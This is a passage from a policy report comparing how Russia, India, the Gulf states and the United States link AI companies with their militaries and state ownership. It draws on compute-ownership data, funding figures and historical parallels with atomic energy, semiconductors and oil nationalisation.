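In these cases the Russian state gained by letting outsiders experiment and then buying, copying or taking over what worked. This is an effective form of civil-military integration, but it is almost the reverse of a central plan that assigns work to companies in advance. It also suits drones better than language models, because a volunteer working in a garage can build a drone but not a frontier model.

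The drones depend on foreign parts too. Bondar examined 705 processors, memory units and sensors that Ukraine's military intelligence listed from recovered Russian drones. Companies headquartered in the United States made more than half of them, and Chinese companies made less than 9 per cent. China is still a major supply route, because traders there and in Hong Kong pass on parts that Western companies may no longer sell to Russia. India was Russia's second-largest supplier of restricted technology in 2024, and its exports included servers with Nvidia chips worth $300 million.

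### Chinese model or Russian habit

A Russian commission that brings generals and technologists together under the president resembles the one Xi Jinping has headed since 2017, but it also has a Soviet precedent. The Soviet Military-Industrial Commission, founded in 1957, coordinated the ministries that designed and built weapons, and a commission of the same name still exists under Putin. The long effort to automate military command, which CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes, also has Soviet roots.

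Soviet scientists had their own tradition in AI. Nocetti (2020), in *The Outsider*, traces it from a 1954 seminar on robots and thought to the mathematician Dmitry Pospelov, whose work had led by the 1980s to more than 300 systems for diagnosis, maintenance and decision support. The field declined in the 1990s, and Russia inherited mainly mathematical training and the habit of putting the armed forces first. Nocetti found that by 2020 the defence sector dominated both basic research and applications. In China, by contrast, commercial labs lead and the army tries to catch up.

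Russian law restricts companies' right to refuse state contracts more than Chinese law does. A 1994 law barred dominant suppliers from refusing them. In July 2022, five months into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, parliament went further and barred all companies, regardless of ownership, from refusing defence contracts when the government has adopted special economic measures for military operations abroad. The war explains why parliament acted then, and the law's content can be explained without reference to China.

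Russian officials study China. The national strategy names China and the United States as the leaders, and in January 2025 Putin told Sberbank to work more closely with Chinese partners. But the 2025 paper on regulation places Russia between the American market and China's system of compulsory approval for algorithms. The government also said that year that it would not pass a general AI law for at least two years. If Russia were set on copying China, it would probably have started with the rules Beijing published in 2023.

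Russian leaders most often give fear of being cut off as their motive. On 26 November 2026 Putin said Russia must not let someone abroad press a button and make everything stop working, according to RIA Novosti's *Путин призвал добиваться независимости ИИ-технологий в России*. Alexander Vedyakhin of Sberbank compares countries with their own language models to a new "nuclear club" (Modern Diplomacy's *Russia Says AI Will Create a New ‘Nuclear Club’ of Global Powers*). European governments that worry about American cloud services have a similar fear of being cut off, although Russia brought about its own isolation by invading Ukraine.

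### What India means by fusion

Indian officials use "civil-military fusion" to mean several things. Army commanders in the border states often mean cooperation with local officials on roads, airfields and villages near the Chinese frontier. The academy that trains senior civil servants has run joint courses with military officers since 2001, after a short war with Pakistan exposed poor coordination. The term is closest to its Chinese meaning when it refers to technology. In September 2025 Defence Minister Rajnath Singh launched a retired general's book on civil-military fusion and called for industry, universities and the armed forces to work together for a common national purpose.

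None of these uses implies that companies have a duty to the army. India has no counterpart to China's fusion commission, and the state is trying to reduce its control of arms production. State-owned companies still made about 77 per cent of defence output by value in the year to March 2025, according to the defence ministry. Indian reformers largely use "fusion" to mean opening defence production to private companies.

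The ministry's main tool for this is Innovations for Defence Excellence (iDEX), which Prime Minister Narendra Modi launched in April 2018. It works in four steps:

1. A branch of the armed forces publishes a problem, such as how to detect small drones.
2. Start-ups compete, and the winner receives a grant of up to 15 million rupees (roughly $180,000) that it must match with its own money. Later versions of the scheme offer considerably more.
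3. The company builds a prototype, and the armed forces test it.
4. If the product works, the armed forces may buy it without holding a new open competition.

By early 2025 the ministry had signed 430 such contracts but had approved the purchase of only 43 products, for about 24 billion rupees ($280 million). The programme's budget for the following year was about 4.5 billion rupees, less than a tenth of 1 per cent of defence spending. A start-up can live on a grant for a year or so, but it needs orders to survive as a military supplier.

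AI has followed the same course. In February 2018 the government asked a task force under Natarajan Chandrasekaran, the chairman of the conglomerate Tata Sons, how to use AI for defence. On its advice the defence ministry created a Defence AI Council in 2019, with an agency to run projects and about a billion rupees a year to spend. In 2022 the ministry displayed 75 military AI products, though this is little evidence of how many are in military use. The state laboratories and the state-owned electronics company Bharat Electronics remain central to this work.

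The IndiaAI Mission is much larger and almost entirely civilian. The cabinet approved it in March 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years, and the electronics ministry runs it. It subsidises computing time, collects data sets and supports companies that build Indian models. In April 2025 the ministry chose the Bengaluru start-up Sarvam to build a national language model and promised it 4,096 H100 chips for six months. None of the mission's seven parts is military. Companies that take the subsidy do not have to supply the army.

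India therefore has one programme that connects start-ups with the armed forces and another that builds frontier-style models, and the two are barely linked. Officials could link them fairly easily, for instance by making military access a condition of receiving the subsidised chips. Under the current design, however, Indian companies are about as free to refuse military work as French or Korean ones.

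### The Emirates: the national security adviser's company

The Emirati company G42, founded in Abu Dhabi in 2018, works on data centres, language models, health and surveillance. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. Its shareholders include Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's state investment funds, and American investors. The government also owns outright the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body that builds the Falcon models and has released most of them for anyone to download.

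G42 is closer to its country's rulers than any Chinese frontier lab is. Its chairman also advises the president on national security, so asking whether the company could refuse the government is nearly meaningless, because he would be refusing himself. At DeepSeek, by contrast, the founder holds control and state investors have only a few per cent.

The Emirati case is the reverse of the invented case of Norland, whose government owned the company but could not make it help the army. The Emirati government may not need to own all of G42 to be confident of its help. G42 has peripheral links to military work. Its mapping company merged with a satellite operator in 2024 to form Space42, which serves the Emirati government and armed forces. EDGE, a state-owned arms conglomerate founded in 2019, builds drones and guided weapons and agreed in 2025 to make drones with the American company Anduril.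 The Emirates has pressing reasons to develop its military technology. Bondar cites reports that Iran used Russian-built drones against the country in 2026.

G42's reliance on American suppliers limits what it can do. The company once used Huawei equipment and held stakes in Chinese technology companies. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, asked the US Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42. He alleged that its chief executive was tied to companies that supported China's military-civil fusion. G42 denied wrongdoing, removed the Chinese equipment and sold the stakes. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, took a seat on its board and signed a security agreement backed by the US and UAE governments.

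American chips followed. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, where G42 is building the first part for OpenAI. In November the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. Each is more powerful than an H100 at the low-precision calculations that AI mostly uses. If Russia's 2030 target is measured in such calculations, this one licence would cover many times as much computing power as the target. But Washington can withhold the next licence, so the ruling family sets G42's goals within limits that the United States decides.

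### Saudi Arabia: a state fund on both sides

Saudi Arabia has gone furthest in formal state ownership of AI. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain in May 2025 as a company owned by the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, and he chairs both. Humain builds data centres and develops ALLaM, a family of Arabic language models first developed by the state's data and AI authority. In October 2025 the state-controlled oil company Aramco agreed in outline to take a large minority stake in Humain.

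The same fund owns Saudi Arabian Military Industries, the main domestic arms maker, which it founded in 2017. If the crown prince wanted an AI model for a Saudi weapon, he could order Humain and the arms maker to work together. In its first months, Humain announced partnerships with American companies such as Nvidia, AMD and xAI, mostly for chips, data centres and commercial software. There is little public evidence that it does military work. This may be because such work is secret, or because the company is young and has other customers.

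Saudi Arabia also has a smaller arms industry to combine with its AI company. The government wants to spend half of its military procurement budget at home by 2030, and says it spent about a quarter there in 2024. Like G42, Humain received permission in November 2025 to buy up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips on conditions set by the United States, so Washington has leverage over Saudi Arabia as well.

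### Owning, steering and gaining

| Case | Who owns the companies? | Who sets their goals? | Does the military have assured access? | Can a company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | The state controls Sberbank; private investors own Yandex | The presidency, with advice from the companies | Yes, in law, though frontier models are weak | No, once wartime measures apply |
| India | Private investors own Sarvam and most start-ups; the state owns the largest arms makers | Companies, influenced by grants and cheap computing | To state laboratories and arms makers; otherwise by contract | Yes, in peacetime |
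| United Arab Emirates | The state, the ruling family and foreign investors | The ruling family, within American limits | Probably, through shared leadership | Hardly |
| Saudi Arabia | A state fund | The crown prince, within American limits | Probably, through a shared owner | Hardly |

State ownership of AI goes further in Saudi Arabia and the Emirates than in China, so these two countries would have to privatise to converge on the Chinese arrangement. The same is partly true of Russia, where a state-controlled bank does work that founders and private investors lead in China.

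Each government wants to pool national resources, but each lacks something that pooling cannot supply. A commission cannot create an advanced chip factory, for example. Russia has wartime powers and trained mathematicians, but it has too few chips and many of its engineers have left. The Gulf states have money and energy, and they rent much of the rest from America. India has engineers and a large market, but its government spends little and buys slowly. The capacity to adopt an innovation, which Horowitz emphasised, explains these results better than political will does. Russia's drones are the clearest gain from joining civilian and military work, and they needed neither a frontier lab nor much central planning.

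Direct imitation of China is hard to find in any of the four countries. Evidence of it would be an official document that names a Chinese institution as the model, or a distinctively Chinese mechanism that a government adopted after seeing it work. Yandex's golden share predates the special management shares in Chinese internet companies. The Emirates appointed a minister for AI in 2017, and Gulf rulers were running industries through state funds long before DeepSeek became known. G42 had Chinese partners and equipment, but these were commercial ties, and it gave them up to get American chips.

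The evidence of borrowing from China is strongest for India, whose generals use nearly the same phrase as Beijing and discuss the Chinese strategy openly. Yet iDEX and the AI task force both began before Karelov's article appeared, and iDEX's closest foreign partner is the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, with which it set up a joint scheme in 2023. In February 2025 the Indian defence ministry cancelled orders for 400 army drones because they contained Chinese parts. Rivalry with China clearly drives Indian policy, but so far India has responded by excluding Chinese components and learning methods from the United States.

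## Money and ownership records: who pays for AI and who owns it

Governments owned a smaller share of the world's AI computing power in 2025 than in 2019. Companies' share rose from just under 40 per cent to about 80 per cent, while the combined share of governments and universities fell from about 60 per cent to about 15 per cent. If countries had been moving towards hard nationalisation since Karelov wrote, governments' share should have risen.

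### Who owns the computers

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled the figures in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* with Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. They searched company announcements, supercomputer rankings and records of notable AI models, and found about 500 systems dating from 2019 to early 2025. To count, a system had to be on a single campus, use chips suited to training AI and, when it began operating, have at least 1 per cent of the performance of the world's leading system. The researchers classed each owner as private or public, with a third category for joint ownership and for private projects that got more than a quarter of their money from a government.

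Ownership of the largest machines also shifted from governments to companies. In 2019 the leader was the US Department of Energy's Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which cost about $200 million. In March 2025 it was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, whose 200,000 chips and supporting hardware were worth about $7 billion. Governments kept buying machines, but the leading public systems became 1.9 times as powerful each year, while the leading company systems became 2.7 times as powerful. Over six years, those rates multiply public performance by about 47 and private performance by almost 390.

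The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power, including about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. One large addition could change the totals. But governments publish more about their computers than companies do, so most of the missing machines are probably private, and the true shift towards companies may be even larger than the recorded one.

Governments have become much more active as buyers of computing systems for AI, although companies have bought far bigger ones. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, uses Epoch's data to count the systems that governments own or back. By 2025 China had 85. Europe and Central Asia had 44, up from 3 in 2018, and North America had 41, nearly seven times as many as in 2018.

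Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives newer figures from a different method. Epoch starts with chipmakers' sales instead of looking for individual computers, then uses company accounts and analysts' estimates to divide the chips among owners. This captures much more of the market. According to Epoch, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter.

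Chinese companies together had just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that this category covers buyers based in China and does not imply that the Chinese government owns the chips. It also leaves out chips smuggled in despite American export controls. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 at between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, so counting the smuggled chips would raise China's share to between 6.5 and 13 per cent.

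Governments promote "sovereign AI" projects, but companies generally own them. Nvidia uses the term for projects meant to give countries outside the United States their own computing power, and made about 15 per cent of its 2025 data-centre revenue from them. It lists Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain as its main markets.

### Private investment and public spending

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. The US government's AI contracts and grants came to about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, including roughly $5.9 billion in 2024. Private investment in 2025 was therefore almost fifty times the government's 2024 spending. The private figure mostly leaves out what technology giants spend on their own data centres. Epoch AI puts the 2025 capital spending of Microsoft, Google and Meta at about $270 billion, although some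 of that is unrelated to AI.

Most of the federal money has little connection with the armed forces. Research grants made up about $5 billion of the 2024 total. Health and science agencies awarded nearly 80 per cent of that grant money, and the Pentagon awarded 2 per cent. The Pentagon's share was much larger in contracts and similar agreements, where it spent about $600 million of the $810 million total. These figures come from public records, so they exclude any secret programmes.

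European governments signed AI contracts worth up to $3.7 billion between 2013 and 2024. Britain accounted for $1.6 billion, Germany for $505 million and France for $320 million. These figures are contract ceilings and exclude grants, so they cannot be compared directly with the American total. Spending accelerated, with Germany committing 40 per cent of its total, and Britain 28 per cent, in 2024 alone.

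No comparable total exists for China. In 2025 Beijing announced a $138 billion state-backed technology fund, which Stanford HAI lists among the year's main AI investments. The fund is supposed to raise that money over 20 years, partly from private investors, and spend it on other technologies as well as AI. That averages about $7 billion a year.

Private investment in AI is far lower in China and Europe than in the United States. In 2024 it was $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain, according to the previous edition of the Stanford report. The Chinese figure is out of date, because DeepSeek alone raised about $16 billion in October 2026. State investors supplied about 27 per cent of that round, so Chinese "private investment" can include a lot of public money.

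Given these figures, the American government would struggle to direct AI companies by funding them. To match private investment, it would have to spend far more than it does now. The Pentagon has now proposed spending on that scale for computers, but not for the companies that build models.

### The Pentagon's plan for its own AI computers

The Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems in the 2026 financial year, including $9.4 billion for aerial drones, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025). For 2027, the *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) requests $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy". More than half is for drones and defences against them. Some of the increase comes from a broader category,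 which now includes items such as supply depots for drone operations.

The most important item for ownership is $46 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure", more than six times the hardware cost of Colossus. The Pentagon wants to replace scattered groups of chips with a planned network that includes large training centres, regional centres near military commands, and computers in containers that troops can take into the field. It would own much of this equipment, although some of the money would go to facilities that contractors own and run.

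It is unclear how quickly the Pentagon would spend the money. MeriTalk says the $46 billion would fund a multi-year effort. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* reports a $29.5 billion plan for 2027 called "AI Arsenal". Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* lists only $4.2 billion in the procurement budget, and nothing for the programme in either of the two previous years. That $4.2 billion depended entirely on reconciliation, a special procedure for budget bills, so the request does not show how much Congress provided.

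The plan, if Congress funded all of it, would partly reverse the decline in public ownership of AI computing. The military could then run AI on its own machines even if a cloud company withdrew its services. But it would still need models, and the best American ones belong to private labs.

### What the Pentagon pays the labs

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The agreements were for prototypes, including AI agents for military and administrative work. When the Pentagon announced the OpenAI agreement, it had committed just under $2 million of the possible $200 million.

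Even if the Pentagon had spent the maximum on all four, the $800 million would have been less than 0.3 per cent of American private AI investment in 2025. Unlike traditional arms makers, these labs could lose such a contract and stay in business, so the amounts give little support to the idea that the Pentagon controls them because it is their main customer.

The contract terms changed more than the amounts of money. Anthropic's agreement originally ruled out two military uses, but from January 2026 the Pentagon required new AI contracts to allow any lawful use. OpenAI said its February 2026 agreement allowed all lawful purposes, but that its models would run only through the cloud, with its own safeguards. A lab that runs its models itself keeps some practical control that it would lose if the Pentagon installed them on government computers.

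Contract values also understate the Pentagon's influence. Anthropic said the Pentagon's penalties could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, many times the value of its agreement, because they also threatened its sales to defence contractors, which feared losing military business.

### From Intel to the AI labs

In August 2025 the American government acquired 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, its largest recent move into ownership. It paid with money it had already promised Intel, mostly as grants for building American chip factories. The government agreed to take no board seat and, with some exceptions, to vote as Intel's board recommends. It can buy a further 5 per cent cheaply if Intel gives up majority ownership of its manufacturing business.

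That last condition shows that the government wanted Intel's factories to stay American-owned. Intel is the only American company that both designs and manufactures advanced processors. The stake gives Intel a reason to keep the factories, but it does not let officials choose the company's products. The Pentagon obtains secure chips from Intel through a separate programme.

The US government also negotiated other deals company by company. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* that in May 2026 the government took stakes in nine quantum-computing companies, including IBM. The government also holds a golden share in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto factory closures and certain other decisions. It obtained the share in return for approving the company's merger with Japan's Nippon Steel.

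On 5 June 2026 Trump told reporters that the government might take shares in AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and said of the public, "You make them a partnership in this revolution." Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, notes that Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, had made a populist argument for public ownership days earlier. Trump was also under pressure from his own supporters. Steve Bannon had been using his radio show and podcast to attack AI companies for destroying jobs and concentrating power, and polls showed growing unease about AI among Trump's voters.

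On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's executives had themselves suggested giving the US government 5 per cent of the company. According to Deutscher, OpenAI had first approached the White House more than a year earlier, and the talks were still at an early stage. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, the stake would have been worth $42.6 billion. In *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, Moon (2026) describes a broader version in which every leading AI company would hand over 5 per cent. Such a scheme might need an act of Congress.

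In an interview on 28 September, Trump told TIME that he would not nationalise the leading labs. When asked why the government did not take shares in them as it had in Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." The government had taken no shares in OpenAI or Anthropic at the time. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the administration had both denied discussing a stake in the company. Trump's enthusiasm seemed to come largely from Intel's share price, since he boasted that the Intel stake had made the government about $60 billion.

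### Sharing profits and giving orders

A government might own part of an AI company to share the profits with the public, to keep a factory in the country, or to have the company work for the army. Only the last is the pooling for military advantage that Karelov had in mind. The American deals and proposals give the government quite different powers.

| Arrangement | What the government receives | What it can make the company do |
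|---|---|---|
| Intel shares | Any rise in value, and dividends if Intel pays them | Little directly; a penalty discourages Intel from giving up its factories |
| U.S. Steel golden share | Vetoes over some business decisions | Keep factories open |
| Levy on some Nvidia chip sales | A cut of the revenue | Pay before it may sell those chips |
| OpenAI's 5 per cent proposal | Shares worth about $43 billion | Nothing that anyone has made public |

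OpenAI's 5 per cent would have been worth roughly $125 to each of about 340 million Americans. The stake would benefit the public, but it would not give the Pentagon any right to the company's models or let the government outvote the other shareholders. To direct the company, the government would also need something like a golden share, a board seat or a requirement that the company supply the armed forces. Deutscher notes that it is unclear whether officials would ask AI companies for the vetoes they got from U.S. Steel.

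Even a small stake could make the government reluctant to regulate OpenAI strictly or buy from its competitors, because the government would make money when OpenAI did well. OpenAI may have seen this as an advantage, which would explain why it offered the shares before anyone forced it to. In that case, the stake would give the company influence over the state. The broader proposal would reduce the favouritism by giving the government equal percentages of several labs, but the government would still have a financial interest in regulating the whole industry lightly.

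The Pentagon is closer to combining ownership with military purposes. Its 2027 budget request includes $1 billion for a National Security Investment Fund, which would invest in technology that takes a long time to develop, including AI hardware and quantum computing. The Pentagon calls this kind of investment its "build and own" function, but it does not mention buying stakes in AI labs. $1 billion would buy only about 0.1 per cent of OpenAI.

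China's success plays little part in any of these ownership proposals for the labs. Trump talked about giving the public a share, and OpenAI made its offer before the first state investment in DeepSeek. The Intel deal has more to do with China, because American officials worry that so many advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims as its own. Their concern is that China might cut off those chips, which doesn't imply admiration for how it organises its AI companies.

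### The return of Nvidia's chief executive

The US government owns no controlling stake in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, but US officials helped decide who runs the company. Jensen Huang stepped down as chief executive on 12 November 2026 amid pressure over his private life, according to *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. There had also been reports that a foreign intelligence operation had targeted him. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, took over temporarily.

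The board brought Huang back on 23 November by a unanimous vote. Its public statement gives two reasons (NVIDIA, 2026). After several meetings, the directors were satisfied with Huang's candour and ability to lead, and "input from senior levels of the United States government" had made them confident that his return posed no national security risk. *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026) also gives the government's input as the reason for this confidence. Trump called the decision "correct and proper" after the announcement.

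The statement doesn't show how much the government influenced the result. Officials may have only answered a factual question about foreign spying that no one else could answer, and a board that ignored such a risk would be failing its shareholders. But Holt (2026), in *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO and president, effective immediately*, recalls that the board had not intended to bring Huang back, so it changed its mind in less than two weeks. The meetings with Huang, the government's input, or pressure from investors and staff could each have caused the change.

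Whatever officials said, Nvidia had good reason to want the government's approval, because it needs licences to export its best chips and Washington takes a cut of some of those sales. The board has also set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls and national security risks, is looking for a chief compliance officer, and is continuing its investigation of the intelligence reports. These steps make security concerns a permanent part of the company's management, but they don't give the government a board seat.

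This is a different kind of influence from setting Nvidia's goals. Nothing in the company's statement suggests that officials asked it to change its research or supply the military on special terms. But it is hard to imagine the directors reinstating Huang if officials had told them he was a risk. The government may have had something close to a veto on a question of national security, and a table of Nvidia's shareholders would not show it.

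### Calculating whether the gap with China is closing

The computing data make it possible to compare the gap at two dates with real numbers instead of invented ones.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that the United States had about 70 per cent of AI supercomputer performance at the start of 2019 and China about 20 per cent. By March 2025 the shares were about 75 and 15 per cent, so the gap had widened from about 50 percentage points to about 60. These estimates are relevant to Karelov's premise that China was catching up, but they do not show whether the two governments treat companies alike, because they measure how much computing power each country had and not who controlled it.

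Measuring a change in state ownership requires the state's share of a company at two dates, and a simple comparison is possible for OpenAI and DeepSeek. At the start of 2026, DeepSeek had taken no outside investment. By October, state investors owned at most about 5 per cent of it.

| What is compared | First date | Second date | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI supercomputer performance | 2019: United States 70%, China 20%; gap 50 points | March 2025: United States 75%, China 15%; gap 60 points | 10 points wider |
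| State's share of a leading lab | January 2026: OpenAI 0%, DeepSeek 0%; no gap | October 2026: OpenAI 0%, DeepSeek about 5%; gap 5 points | 5 points wider |

The second gap grew because China's national AI fund bought a stake in DeepSeek while the US government took none in OpenAI. If the US government accepted 5 per cent of OpenAI, the gap would disappear and the two countries would have converged by this measure. But the Chinese fund got better terms than DeepSeek's other investors, whereas OpenAI was offering to share its gains, so equal stakes could reflect quite different relationships between the state and the lab. The comparison also covers only one lab from each country, and Google and Alibaba would give different results.

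The choice of dates also matters. Pilz and colleagues found that China's share of computing performance rose to about 40 per cent by the start of 2022 and then fell, so data ending there would have made China appear to be catching up fast. The researchers are not sure whether the rise was real or came from gaps in their data. Epoch's newer figure of 5 per cent should not be used to extend the series, because it is based on where the computers' owners are based, while the earlier figures are based on where the computers are located.

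The size of the American lead also depends on the unit. The American and Chinese shares in March 2025 imply a ratio of five to one. In H100-equivalents, which give chips credit for faster, less precise calculations, the United States has 850,000 and China 110,000 in the same dataset, or almost eight to one. More recent evidence suggests the gap in computing power will keep growing. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

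Ownership data also show who bought the chips, not who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google, and Epoch AI credits those chips to the cloud companies. Chinese companies can rent computers abroad that are not counted in China's share. In September 2026, Epoch began publishing separate estimates of chip use by five leading developers (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

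Governments can also rent computing power, so owning less of it need not leave them with less to use. The concentration of chips in five American companies may even make it easier for governments to influence labs. A government could put pressure on a lab through the company that rents it computers, without acquiring any shares in the lab.

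## Historical comparisons: when governments took over earlier technologies

In 1946 the US Congress made it illegal for private companies to own plants that could produce the material for an atomic bomb. It never banned private ownership of chipmakers, although the government was at first almost the only buyer of the most advanced chips. In the 1970s one oil-producing country after another took over foreign companies' property. These cases differ in who had the expertise, how large the civilian market was, what led the state to act and whether other countries copied it.

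### Atomic energy: a state monopoly from the start

The US Army began the Manhattan Project in 1942, fearing that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Physicists came from universities, and companies such as DuPont built and ran the plants under contract, but the government paid for and owned them. There was no civilian market for plutonium or enriched uranium, so the government had no existing industry to take over.

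Congress turned the wartime project into a peacetime monopoly with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*:

- A new Atomic Energy Commission owned all fissionable material and every plant able to make enough of it for a bomb.
- Anyone who passed on secret atomic data in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty.
- Congress cancelled patents that were useful only for making weapons or fissionable material, and promised to compensate the owners.
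- Companies needed a licence for any commercial use. The Commission could not issue one until Congress had had 90 days to consider a report on the effects.

According to the Nuclear Museum, one member of the US Atomic Energy Commission said Congress had never before given an agency such sweeping authority in peacetime. Companies still ran plants under contract and could refuse contracts, but they could not make fissionable material for themselves. The president could order the Commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces.

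The monopoly loosened in 1954, when Congress let private companies own reactors under licence. *Atomic Energy Acts*, an encyclopedia entry, gives two reasons. The Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, which made extreme secrecy less useful and allies more important, and Republicans had long wanted private ownership. The second reason probably explains the timing better, because the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in 1949 but the law changed only after Republicans won the presidency and Congress. Either way, the American government gave up some control after its rival had caught up, whereas Karelov expected rivalry to tighten government control.

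Britain, France and the Soviet Union also developed atomic energy through the state. Soviet spies stole American bomb designs, but the Soviet state already owned the country's industry, so it did not need to copy American state ownership. France founded its atomic energy commission in October 1945, ten months before President Truman signed the US Atomic Energy Act. These governments had similar reasons for state control. The work was very expensive, had a military purpose and offered private investors no early profit.

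### Semiconductors: a military customer and private owners

Private companies had most of the expertise in semiconductors. AT&T's Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947. In 1958 and 1959, engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild developed the first integrated circuits, which put several components on one chip. These chips were too expensive for most civilian products, but the designers of the Minuteman II missile and the Apollo spacecraft's computer needed small, light electronics and could pay for them.

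In *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971), the economist John Tilton estimated that the US government bought all the integrated circuits that American companies made in 1962, but only 37 per cent in 1968. Over the same period the average price fell from $50 to $2.33. Military orders had helped companies learn to make chips cheaply, and civilian demand then outgrew military demand. The Pentagon had little reason to own the companies because it could buy the chips it needed.

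The closest precedent for Karelov's claim came two decades later. From 1976 to 1980 the Japanese government and five electronics companies ran a joint research programme on advanced chips, and by the mid-1980s Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips. In 1987 American chipmakers responded by forming a research consortium, Sematech, and the Pentagon paid about half its costs. The leading country had copied a rival that had caught up, but it copied only shared research and public funding, which are much easier to adopt than state command of an industry. Companies joined Sematech voluntarily and stayed private, and the consortium gave up federal funding in the 1990s.

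### Oil: nationalisation that spread by example

Before the takeovers, foreign companies set the official price of Persian Gulf oil and decided how much to produce, according to *The Role of Expropriation* (1981). Host governments mainly taxed the proceeds. The companies had the engineers and the access to foreign buyers. The civilian market for oil was already enormous.

The political scientist Stephen Kobrin counted expropriations of foreign companies in developing countries from 1960 to 1979, across all industries. He counted all forced sales in the same industry, country and year as one act, so the seizure of 233 tea estates in Sri Lanka would count the same as the seizure of one huge copper company in Chile. Using data that run to 1985, Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, reports 598 acts across 79 countries. Most took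 place in the 1970s, and the number fell sharply after 1980. Of more than 300 governments, 28 carried out 374 of the acts, or over 62 per cent.

Kennedy attributes these mass expropriations to resentment of dependence on foreigners, usually with colonial roots. In the most common pattern, a nationalist leader took power by force, had the army's support and regarded the old regime's contracts as illegitimate. *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector*, by Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, also finds that governments were more likely to nationalise oil when prices were high and political institutions were weak. In their model, a government cannot credibly promise never to seize the wells and a company cannot credibly promise to pay high taxes, so when prices rise the government may nationalise even when a deal could have left both sides better off.

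Governments also influenced one another by example. In *Diffusion as an Explanation of Oil Nationalization* (1985), Kobrin argues that the takeovers in Mexico in 1938 and Iran in 1951 discouraged other governments, because the oil companies punished both countries by shutting them out of world markets. The North African nationalisations of 1971 showed that a government could now take over its oil industry without such punishment. Mahdavi (2014) similarly argues that each country has much less to lose by nationalising as more countries do it.

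Of the three cases, oil best supports Karelov's idea that governments imitate a visible success. But the success that mattered was surviving the companies' retaliation, and governments did not need to believe that state ownership would produce more oil. The equivalent in AI would be a government seizing a foreign company's data centre without losing access to chips or software as a result.

Kobrin gave four reasons why expropriations had begun to decline by the late 1970s. Governments had already taken most of the mines and oilfields, memories of colonial rule were fading, and countries needed foreign capital. Most important, in his view, officials had gained enough technical and managerial skill to regulate foreign companies without owning them. *The Demise of Expropriation as an Instrument of LDC Policy 1980-1992* found that the decline continued, and noted that many governments were by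 then protecting foreign investors and selling state companies.

### Which of these features AI shares

| | Atomic energy | Semiconductors | Oil | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the expertise? | Scientists and contractors working for the government | Private companies | Foreign companies | Mostly private labs |
| How large was the civilian market? | There was none at first | Small, then much larger than the military one | Very large | Very large |
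| What triggered state control? | Fear of a German bomb | No takeover; Japanese competition led to subsidies | Resentment of foreign control, high prices and new regimes | No government has seized a frontier lab |
| Did countries copy one another? | They acted alike for similar reasons | The United States borrowed Japan's joint research | Yes, once takeovers succeeded | Little direct copying of China |

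American AI most resembles semiconductors in the 1970s, when private companies had the expertise and civilian customers paid for most of the progress. But the military never needed a chipmaker's permission to use the chips it bought however it wanted. AI companies can restrict military uses, as Anthropic did, which gives officials a new reason to want control.

The resemblance to oil is stronger for countries that depend on American AI, because foreign companies control something these countries consider essential. But an oilfield stays where it is when its owners leave. A government that seized an American company's data centre would get the chips, but the company could stop updating the software, and its researchers would probably be in California.

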